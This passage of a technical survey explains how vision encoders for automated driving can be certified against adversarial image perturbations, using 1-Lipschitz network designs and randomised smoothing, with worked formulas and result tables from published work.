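where L_φ is again the head constant. With the margin of 0.4 and head constant of 2 from the earlier example, this is 3.2 at a budget of 8/255. With a margin of 0.004, the same successful attack proves only that L_E is at least 0.032. The collisions on NAVSIM could therefore come from steep encoders, from steep scoring heads or from candidates with nearly equal scores. Measuring the margins takes one ordinary run of the planner per frame, and it would show whether constraining the encoder is likely to help.

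## Training encoders with a known constant

The product bound for an ordinary ResNet-18 is about 6 × 10¹⁴ because ordinary training does nothing to keep the layers' norms small. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is also at most 1, however many layers there are. Researchers call a network built this way a 1-Lipschitz network. Its constant is known before training starts, so the remaining difficulty is making it perform its task well. Distances in this section are Euclidean.

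### The ratio of margin to constant

Lowering a classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not by itself increase its certified radius. For example, a classifier with a constant of 50 and a margin of 10 on some image has a certified radius of 10 / (50√2), or about 0.14. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 50 lowers the constant to 1, but it also lowers the margin to 0.2, so the radius is still 0.14.

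Shrinking an encoder's features lowers its Lipschitz constant, but a steeper decoder can undo the effect. Limiting only the encoder's constant during training therefore does not limit the constant of the whole model. For a planner that chooses among candidates, training has to raise the margin between the top two scores relative to the whole model's constant. For a steering output, the tolerance in degrees replaces the margin.

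Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the direction where the margin falls fastest reduces it to zero. The network's Lipschitz constant near this image must therefore be at least 10.2 / (0.07√2), or about 100. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, thirty times smaller, but this gives it a certified radius of about 0.24, within which no change in any direction can alter its decision.

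### Adding a penalty

The mildest way to hold the constant down is to add a term to the training loss. Parseval networks, from 2017, use

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where W is a layer's weight matrix, the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The term is zero exactly when all the singular values of W are 1. A gradient step of the right size on this term alone turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

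During training, the task loss keeps moving the singular values away from 1, and repeating the correction until it converges after every update would take too long, so they end up near 1 but not exactly 1. If the largest is 1.05 in each of twenty layers, the product is about 2.7. A penalty therefore makes the product bound small, but we still have to compute the bound after training.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, save computation by checking each layer only in a few random directions. They collect these directions in a matrix G and penalise any positive eigenvalue of Gᵀ(WᵀW − τI)G, where √τ is meant to bound the layer's norm. They state that the bound holds with high probability. That is reasonable for weights chosen independently of G, but G stays fixed while training shapes the weights. A layer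 can satisfy the penalty completely and still stretch some direction outside G by a large factor, so a certificate needs a fresh upper bound on every norm.

The reported Lipschitz bound is 13.58 for a CIFAR-10 network with 83 percent accuracy. It is about 65,000 for a ResNet-18 with 63 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With a constant that large, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.0001.

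### Layers that cannot exceed 1

In a parameterised layer, training adjusts a set of unconstrained numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into weights. The formula makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for any values of those numbers, so the usual training software works unchanged.

The simplest formula divides W by its spectral norm. This turns diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.17), which is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks vectors in one direction to a sixth of their length. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ at each layer. If a typical vector shrinks to 0.8 of its length per layer, about 1 percent of the gradient is left after twenty layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Differences between images shrink in the same way on the forward pass, which reduces the margins. An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems because all its singular values are 1.

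Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonal layers from a matrix V of free parameters that has fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Call the product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ P. It projects any vector onto the directions spanned by the columns of V. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P, and P is also symmetric. Therefore

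WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I,

which makes W orthogonal for every V with independent columns.

Take V = (1, 2)ᵀ. Then VᵀV = 5, and

W = [ 0.6, −0.8 ; −0.8, −0.6 ].

This matrix is a reflection that reverses the vector (1, 2) and leaves (2, −1), which is at right angles to it, unchanged. The vector (3, 4) becomes (−1.4, −4.8), and both have length 5. A training step that moves V to (1.1, 1.9) gives a slightly different reflection. Lengthening V to (10, 20) gives the same one, so training can't raise the constant by enlarging the parameters.

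If V were square, P would be the identity and W would always be −I, so there would be nothing to learn. V therefore has fewer columns than rows, typically half as many. Representing a rotation takes two of these reflection layers in a row.

Making the small filter matrix orthogonal does not make a convolution orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the image and the filter, apply the formula to the matrix at each frequency, and transform back. They first pad the image with zeros so that opposite edges don't mix, then crop the result. Padding preserves distances and cropping cannot increase them, so the Lipschitz constant stays at most 1.

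Some older formulas reach an orthogonal matrix only in the limit. Lai and colleagues point out that one such formula cuts off an infinite series, which can leave the Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. Another uses repeated Newton steps, and in their tests it failed to produce an orthogonal layer from a common random initialization.

Residual blocks can be 1-Lipschitz too. The general bound for x + φ(x) is 1 + Lip(φ), but a layer listed by Brau and colleagues subtracts a carefully matched term:

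x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

When x is a single number, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x.

### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) stores the orthogonal matrix W itself and changes the optimiser to keep it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step leaves the set of orthogonal matrices, just as a straight step along a tangent leaves a circle. The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set. It then uses the rest to compute a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and multiplies W by exp(A). The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal.

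In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle. Computing exponentials of large matrices is slow, so the program uses I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps and adds more terms for larger ones. For a rotation of 0.01 radians, the three-term formula stretches vectors by about one part in a billion. These errors add up over many steps, so the program resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

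According to Brau and colleagues, no method of this kind is known for convolution filters. LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes them back. Hu and colleagues prove that, with wrap-around edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign, so using shifts instead of convolutions is less restrictive than it seems.

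The encoders are trained in a 16-bit number format, which cannot store an exactly orthogonal matrix. The Lipschitz constant, which is 1 in theory, is therefore only approximately 1 on the machine, and a rigorous certificate has to account for the difference.

### Activations that keep distances

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can reduce it to zero. For example, it maps both −1 and −3 to 0 and passes no gradient back for either. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of neurons. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient's length doesn't change as it passes back.

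The function |x| shows the benefit of sorting. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has a product bound of 2, and reducing that bound to 1 would halve the output. With sorting, the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, and the sort puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1.

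LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Combined with orthogonal mixing, this can reproduce sorting the channels in pairs. Several of these networks pool each region of the feature map by taking the square root of the sum of squares instead of the maximum, which keeps more of the gradient.

### Choosing the constants of an encoder and decoder

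We can give a network any Lipschitz constant M by rescaling 1-Lipschitz layers. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) multiply the output of each of k layers by M^(1/k). For M = 10 and three layers, the factor is about 2.15.

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for the code, and the actual code is a random draw, so any guarantee about the reconstruction is a probability. Let b be the constant of the encoder's mean, a the constant of the decoder, and s the norm of a fixed spread. Two reconstructions, one from the original image and one from the perturbed image, differ by at most r with probability above p if the perturbation is smaller than

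(1/b) · √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4s²).

The proof bounds the average squared distance between the two codes by b²‖δ‖² + 4s². It then applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average. Every number in the formula can be fixed before training, so the guarantee covers all images and does not depend on how training turns out.

For r = 8, p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the guaranteed perturbation is 0.22 if both constants are 5, and 0.053 if both are 10. Without the random draw, constants of 5 would guarantee 8 / 25 = 0.32 with certainty. These guarantees are weak because, on the handwritten digits that Barrett and colleagues used, a difference of 8 is as large as changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.29, and the reconstruction has to stay within that difference only half the time. In attacks, the real margins appeared larger than the guaranteed ones.

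Constants between about 5 and 10 were useful in these experiments. Smaller constants gave poor reconstructions, and larger ones left the networks about as fragile as ordinary ones. The constrained encoders also spread their codes over a much wider area, as expected from the scaling argument, since a decoder that can't magnify small differences needs codes that lie farther apart.

### Losses and temperature

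With the constant fixed, the training loss determines the margins. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. An ordinary network can increase its scores without limit until the penalty is negligible, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so it matters how the loss scales the scores.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, multiply the scores by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy, and divide the result by τ. With two classes and a margin M, the slope of this loss, which is the strength with which it pushes the margin up, is

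1 / (1 + e^(τM)).

For a margin of 0.34, the push is 0.42 if the temperature τ is 1 and 0.001 if τ is 20. At the high temperature, the loss is already low for small margins, so training concentrates on images that are still wrong and accuracy rises. At the low temperature, training keeps enlarging margins that are already positive, which improves robustness but lowers accuracy. Some papers divide the scores by the temperature, in which case a high value makes the network more robust.

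Another way to require larger margins is to put the correct class at a disadvantage during training, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did with their offset of √2 · c · L. GloRo, the training method whose certifier Tobler and colleagues found to be flawed, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. An image is certified at radius ε exactly when the extra class scores below the top original class, so ordinary training on the enlarged set of classes also trains for certification.

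A network with a small constant can't have large margins everywhere. Lai and colleagues support this with a bound on the network's capacity to fit its training data, which shrinks in proportion to L. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin, by multiplying the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. A rival method that rewards every increase in margin reached 0.275, and its radii varied more between images.

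### The radii that classifiers reach

The table shows the best results for LipNeXt and for BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues. The figures under each radius are certified robust accuracy, in percent. All the results except the two for LipNeXt on ImageNet come from training with extra images from a generative model.

| Test images and network | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 |
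|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 | |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | | |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for 1 | 41.0 | | | 22.4 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of radius 0.42 spread evenly over them changes each value by about 2 steps out of 255. On a larger image, such as the planner's panorama, a perturbation of the same radius spread evenly changes each value much less. Covering the usual attack budget of 8/255 per value there takes a radius of 27.8.

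Larger networks and more training data both raise certified accuracy, though the gains from data come slowly. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent by making a 32-layer network four times wider. Deepening another network from 64 to 128 layers brought no further gain. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy.

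### Certified segmentation of street scenes

A segmentation network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, which is closer to what a driving encoder has to represent. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues trained a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a widely used convolutional design, in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025). To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing, they divide the result by √N where the network concatenates N branches and by N where it adds them.

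Let f(x) be the array of class scores for all pixels and h a measure of quality, such as the share of pixels with the correct class. If f has constant L, then

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of h(f(x + δ)) ≥ min over ‖α‖ ≤ L·ε of h(f(x) + α).

The left side is the true worst case over image changes δ. The right side is the worst case over all score changes α of length up to L·ε, including many that no image change could cause, so it is never higher than the left side. It is also much easier to compute.

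The total score change across all pixels is limited. Each correctly classified pixel has its own radius, its margin divided by √2 · L, and an attack of size ε can change the predicted classes of several pixels only if their squared radii add up to at most ε². The program sorts the radii from smallest to largest and adds up the squares until they exceed ε². Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08, and ε is 0.1. The first three squares add up to 0.0045 and all four to 0.0109, which is more than the limit of 0.01. At most three of the pixels can change class in the same attack, although each of the four could change on its own.

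Massena and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, with images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The certified pixel accuracy was 81.8 percent at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3 percent at 0.17. The network and the certificate together took about 0.1 seconds per image. Certificates based on random noise reached 83.1 and 84.8 percent but took about a minute per image.

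Most pixels in a street scene belong to large areas such as road and buildings, so a high pixel accuracy can hide the loss of small objects. For the class "person", Massena and colleagues bounded the overlap between predicted and true areas, measured as the intersection divided by the union:

| Radius | Guaranteed overlap for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

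At the radius where more than four fifths of all pixels are certified, the certificate guarantees almost nothing about pedestrians. The actual network may do better, because the inequality allows for an attack that concentrates the entire permitted change in the scores on these few pixels. The radius is also small. A change of 0.1 could alter one colour value by 25 steps out of 255, or all three million values by about a seventieth of a step each.

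### A more robust detector without a certificate

Object detectors also have to locate objects. Lébé and colleagues modified SSD, a detector that predicts classes and boxes at many positions in several feature maps and then discards duplicates. Their version, LipSSD, published in July 2026, has an encoder made of orthogonalised convolutions, sorting activations and pooling layers with known constants. The head that predicts classes is also constrained, but the head that predicts boxes is not. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers to improve accuracy, which makes the constant larger.

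They tested the detectors on KITTI, a set of driving images with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and resized the images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The scores in the table are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50 percent. The attacker knows the weights. One attack targets the class predictions, one targets the box positions, and one is meant to make the detectors miss objects.

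| Attack and Euclidean budget | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Classes, 1 | 22.9 | 53.8 | 65.3 |
| Boxes, 1 | 27.5 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Vanishing, 1 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Boxes, 3 | 7.0 | 34.4 | 48.9 |
| Vanishing, 3 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |

The improvement is large and came without training on attacked images. A budget of 1 is ten times the radius at which Massena and colleagues certified street scenes. But Lébé and colleagues' results come from attacks, and they give no certificate.

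A bound on the encoder is not a full certificate, partly because the box head is unconstrained. If the features can move by 3 and the head stretches distances by a factor of 100, the raw box values can move by 300. These values are the most important part of the output for a car that estimates distance from the position and size of a box. We could bound the head's Lipschitz constant using the norm of its trained weights, as with any other convolution, but the bound would probably be large because nothing in training kept it small. A full certificate would also have to account for changes in the step that discards duplicate boxes.

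A similar change to FCOS, another detector, gave similar results on KITTI. Its score without an attack fell from 78.7 to 74.7, and its score under the class attack with a budget of 1 rose from 35.1 to 69.0.

Constrained layers can also be combined with training on attacked images. Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and SLipSSD on class and box attacks, using Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. SSD did slightly better against those two attacks, but SLipSSD did better against the four attacks not used in training. Under one of those four, designed to change the objects' labels, SLipSSD scored 53.7 and SSD scored 38.4.

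### What the constraint costs

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the task. LipSSD scored 3 points below SSD on KITTI but 22 points below it on Pascal VOC (56.6 against 78.7). On Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues trained the same DeepLabV3 design with and without the constraint. With it, pixel accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 92.1 percent, but the overlap averaged over all classes fell from 64.6 to 51.8 percent. They had tuned this constrained network for accuracy, and its decisions were too fragile for useful certificates. To get larger margins, they had to accept lower accuracy in the networks they certified.

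Training a LipSSD took about twice as long as training an SSD. Much of the extra time is spent computing the orthogonal weights, which is done once per update regardless of the number of images. For their segmentation network, Massena and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.4 times with 30 images per update and 1.09 times with 100. After training, ordinary convolutions with stored weights run at full speed, but layers that use a Fourier transform, like BRONet's, must compute it for every image.

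Developers also lose their usual starting point for detectors and planners, an encoder already trained on a large image collection, because its weights aren't orthogonal. Lébé and colleagues had to train from scratch, and they suggest that pretraining encoders under the orthogonality constraint could recover some of the lost accuracy.

The largest gap is the lack of strong certificates for transformers. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Many planners use attention in the scoring head even if their encoder is convolutional, so they would still need a bound on the head after adopting a 1-Lipschitz encoder. If such a planner had the margin of 0.4 and head constant of 2 from the earlier example, its features could move by 0.1 without changing its choice. A 1-Lipschitz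 encoder would then certify an image change of 0.1, the smaller of the two radii tested on Cityscapes.

### Can such networks represent enough?

A 1-Lipschitz network may be unable to represent the function that a task requires. This is less of a problem for classification, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. The constraint does limit the margins, so two images from different classes that lie close together can't both have large margins.

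A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers may be unable to approximate a suitable function even when one exists. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate every Lipschitz function, but their proof applies to distances in the maximum norm. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Both results concern functions with a single output, whereas an encoder has thousands. According to Brau and colleagues, the general case with several outputs is open. The theorems also don't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

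For outputs in physical units, the task sets a minimum Lipschitz constant. Suppose the car ahead brakes, and its brake light raises the red values of a 10 by 10 pixel patch by 0.5, which changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 5. If the correct braking then rises from 0 to 5 metres per second squared, any model that responds correctly has a constant of at least 1. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres per second squared, its global constant can certify a radius of at most 0.5. If the car is farther away and the light covers only 2 by 2 pixels, the image changes by 1, so the constant must be at least 5 and the radius is at most 0.1. A more expressive network can't improve on these figures, because they follow from how little the image changes when the correct action changes.

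## Obtaining a certificate by adding noise

The methods so far need a bound on the network itself, either computed from the trained weights or imposed during training. Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the weights. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every noisy copy and combines the outputs. The combined model has a known Lipschitz constant on a suitable scale even if the original network has none, so the method also works for transformers. Distances are Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

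### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier's decision on one image as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy, add to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
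3. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
5. If p is above 1/2, output A with a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

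Let P(x) be the probability that the network outputs A on a noisy copy of x. The radius comes from bounding how far P can fall when a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Since we know nothing else about the network, we assume the worst case, in which the images it assigns to A have probability P(x) under the original cloud and as little as possible under the shifted one. How much likelier a point is under the shifted cloud than under the original depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, and increases with that distance. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side that δ points away from.

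Along that direction the noise is a single normal number, so the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(P(x)) from x. The perturbation brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖, which gives

Φ⁻¹(P(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(P(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Swapping the two images gives the same limit in the other direction. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(P) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any encoder. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the certificate in this Lipschitz form.

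Class A keeps its majority as long as P is above 1/2, or equivalently, Φ⁻¹(P) is above 0. This holds for every perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. With more than two classes, we can also use an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability. The gap between the two transformed scores shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

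Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a network with a flat decision boundary reaches the limit. Their theorem also holds for networks with random outputs, so a diffusion planner that starts from new noise in every frame does not need a separate proof for each draw, as long as every vote uses a new draw.

### How large the radius can get

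A radius of 1.16 is large by the standards of the previous section, but covering a budget of 8/255 per value on the planner's panorama requires a radius of 27.8, about 24 times as large. A perturbation of size 1.16 spread evenly over the panorama changes each value by a third of 1/255. To reach a radius of 27.8 at a probability of 0.99, σ would have to be about 12, which is twelve times the range from black to white.

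More votes don't help much. Even if every copy gets the same class, a finite number of votes can't prove that the probability is 1. At 99.9 percent confidence and σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives these limits:

| Votes, all for the same class | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

To certify 1.16 with 1,000 votes, at most one of them may go to another class.

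Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and their noise averages out. Doubling the width and height lets us double σ, which doubles the certified radius. But the image then has four times as many pixel values, so the Euclidean norm of an 8/255 perturbation also doubles, and the higher resolution gives no advantage for a maximum-norm budget.

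The network also has to recognise objects through the noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. The table shows their results on 500 ImageNet photographs, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

At radius 1, both figures are well above the 22.4 and 41 percent that LipNeXt reached seven years later, but certificates from smoothing are probabilistic and take far more computation.

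Salman and colleagues improved the smoothed classifier by training on attacked images. Their attack averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies of an image and changes the image to lower the average for the correct class. This training raised certified accuracy from 49 to 56 percent at radius 0.5 and from 19 to 28 percent at radius 2. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the network without noise, gave noticeably worse certificates.

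### Steering angles, boxes and trajectories

A steering network outputs a number rather than a vote, so the obvious way to combine its outputs over noisy copies of the input is to take their mean. The certificate for a mean is weak because it depends on the full range of possible outputs. Suppose the angle can be anywhere from −25 to 25 degrees and the mean is 0, which becomes 0.5 when the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 0.1σ can raise this to at most Φ(0.1), or about 0.54, which corresponds to an angle of 2 degrees. The bound would be the same even if all the noisy copies gave angles within half a degree of each other.

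*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead of the mean. For any threshold t, the share of noisy outputs below t is a probability, so the 1/σ limit applies to it. After any perturbation of length up to ε, the new median therefore lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original noisy outputs. If the angles are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, a perturbation of 0.1σ can move the median by at most 0.05 degrees, a fortieth of the bound for the mean.

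Chiang and colleagues applied this to YOLOv3, an object detector, treating each corner coordinate and each label as a separate number. The detector may list the same objects in a different order for each noisy copy, so the program first groups the boxes by label and location and sorts them within each group. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.36, each median is guaranteed to stay between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The program certifies a box if all 16 combinations of the extreme coordinates overlap the true box by at least 50 percent.

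On 5,000 everyday photographs, smoothing lowered the detector's average precision from 48.7 to about 32 percent, and the certified average precision was about 4 percent. A denoising network cleaned each noisy copy before detection, because the detector had never trained on noise. Without the denoising network, average precision was 9.5 percent after smoothing, and the certified value was 0.4 percent.

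An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 percent, so Chiang and colleagues consider the certificate loose. But they estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while Salman and colleagues used up to 128, so the attack may also have been weak.

If a planner chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, we could certify the one that wins a vote among the noisy copies. With thousands of candidates, though, similar trajectories may split the vote so that none gets a majority. We can avoid this by counting votes for groups of similar trajectories and then driving one from the winning group. The certificate covers the group, so every trajectory in it has to be acceptable.

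### Features

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, extend the method to any output with a measure of distance, including an encoder's features. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Let R be the radius of a ball around this centre that still contains more than half of the outputs after any allowed perturbation. The smallest ball for the perturbed input also contains at least half of those outputs, and its radius is at most R. The two balls therefore share a point, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

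Finding the smallest ball is hard, so the program picks the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the guaranteed limit to 3R. We can use this limit as r in the margin condition for a scoring head, provided the head receives the smoothed features.

The limit doesn't shrink to zero with the budget, because R is at least the radius that contains half of the outputs. Suppose noise in the image gives each of 1,000 features an independent normal error of 0.1. The outputs then lie about 3.2 from their centre, and the limit is at least 6.3 even for a tiny perturbation. Taking the median of each feature separately would give a limit of 0.32 for a budget of 0.1σ. In this example, centre smoothing is better only for budgets above about 2σ.

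### Predicting other drivers

Researchers have recently applied smoothing to models that predict where other vehicles will go. The input to these models is recorded motion instead of images, so the budget covers errors or deception in the tracked motion.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged predictions over 20 noisy copies of each input. On recordings from German roundabouts, attacks that shifted a vehicle's past positions by up to a metre raised the average error of the predictor Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 6.3 metres. With smoothing in both training and use, the best setting reduced the error under attack to 0.93 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.50 metres. Smoothing a predictor that had not trained on noise sometimes made its predictions worse. Schumann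 and colleagues did not compute certificates, and 20 copies would be too few to certify a large radius. Even if all 20 agreed on whether a car will yield, the certified radius at 99.9 percent confidence would be only 0.55σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Averaging also causes problems when a driver has two distinct options. If half the predictions have an oncoming car turning across our path and half have it waiting, their average is a half-completed turn that no driver intends. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the noisy predictions into clusters, discards outliers and averages within each cluster. The smoothed predictor picks one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to cluster size. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the prediction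 falls inside a set of boxes around the clusters.

The test used 200 left-turn situations from a driving simulator. The predictor receives 18 numbers describing the other car's acceleration and turning, and outputs that car's positions over the next two seconds. Our car goes ahead if the predicted probability that the other will wait is above 95 percent. With clustering, both cars went in 2.5 percent of situations, compared with 7.5 percent with a plain mean and 16.5 percent with a mean that leaves out outliers. The two averaging methods had merged the two options, waiting and going, and produced overconfident predictions. These rates were measured, not certified, and the certified bounds can become weaker as the number of clusters grows.

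### Adding the noise after the encoder

Smoothing is slow because every noisy copy passes through the whole network. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) run the encoder once on the clean image and add the noise to its features, so only the rest of the network has to run thousands of times.

The votes then give a certified radius for changes in the features. We divide this radius by L, a bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, to get the radius for the image. For an ordinary ResNet-18 with a product bound of 6 × 10¹⁴, the image radius would be practically zero. Zeng and colleagues use orthogonal layers, so L is 1 and the image radius equals the feature radius.

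The table shows their results for σ = 0.25.

| Test images | Orthogonal share of the network | Time per certificate | Average radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None, noise on the image | 11.2 s | 0.472 | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9/18 | 7.9 s | 0.444 | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13/18 | 6.1 s | 0.387 | 71.3% |
| ImageNet | None, noise on the image | 99.8 s | 0.654 | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | 16/34 | 47.9 s | 0.532 | 69.7% |

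On ImageNet, the method halved the time and reduced the average radius by 19 percent. Zeng and colleagues give 14 percent in their text, which does not match their figures. Making more of the network orthogonal saves more time but lowers accuracy, for the reasons given in the previous section.

A driving model could save more time, because its decoder is often much smaller than its encoder. The planning part of Transfuser takes 0.2 milliseconds per run, so 1,000 runs would take 0.2 seconds in sequence and less in parallel. But someone would first have to train an orthogonal encoder that works well for driving.

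### The cost in a vehicle

With 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 10 frames a second, the car has to run the network 10,000 times a second. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for 100,000 passes of a ResNet-50, so 10,000 passes would take 11 seconds. The planner's panorama has about five times as many pixels as a standard ImageNet input, which brings the computing time for each second of driving to nearly a minute. Dozens of graphics cards like the one Cohen and colleagues used would have to work in parallel to process the frames in real time. Newer hardware is faster, but the car also needs it for other tasks.

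As *Position* (2025) notes, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. If engineers certify the model in the laboratory and then drive with the original network, a single run of that network on the camera frame has no guarantee. A Lipschitz bound computed from the weights does cover the original network.

The car could use fewer copies if it needed only a decision and not a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image. It abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close, compared with 4 percent with 1,000 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. A car therefore needs a safe response for frames without a decision. An attacker can make such frames more common, since a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the vote almost tied.

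*RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of passes with one pass through a second network, trained in advance to estimate the vote. A calibration step turns this estimate into a cautious lower bound on the winning class's probability. This kind of calibration relies on new images resembling the calibration images, and an attacked frame may not resemble them.

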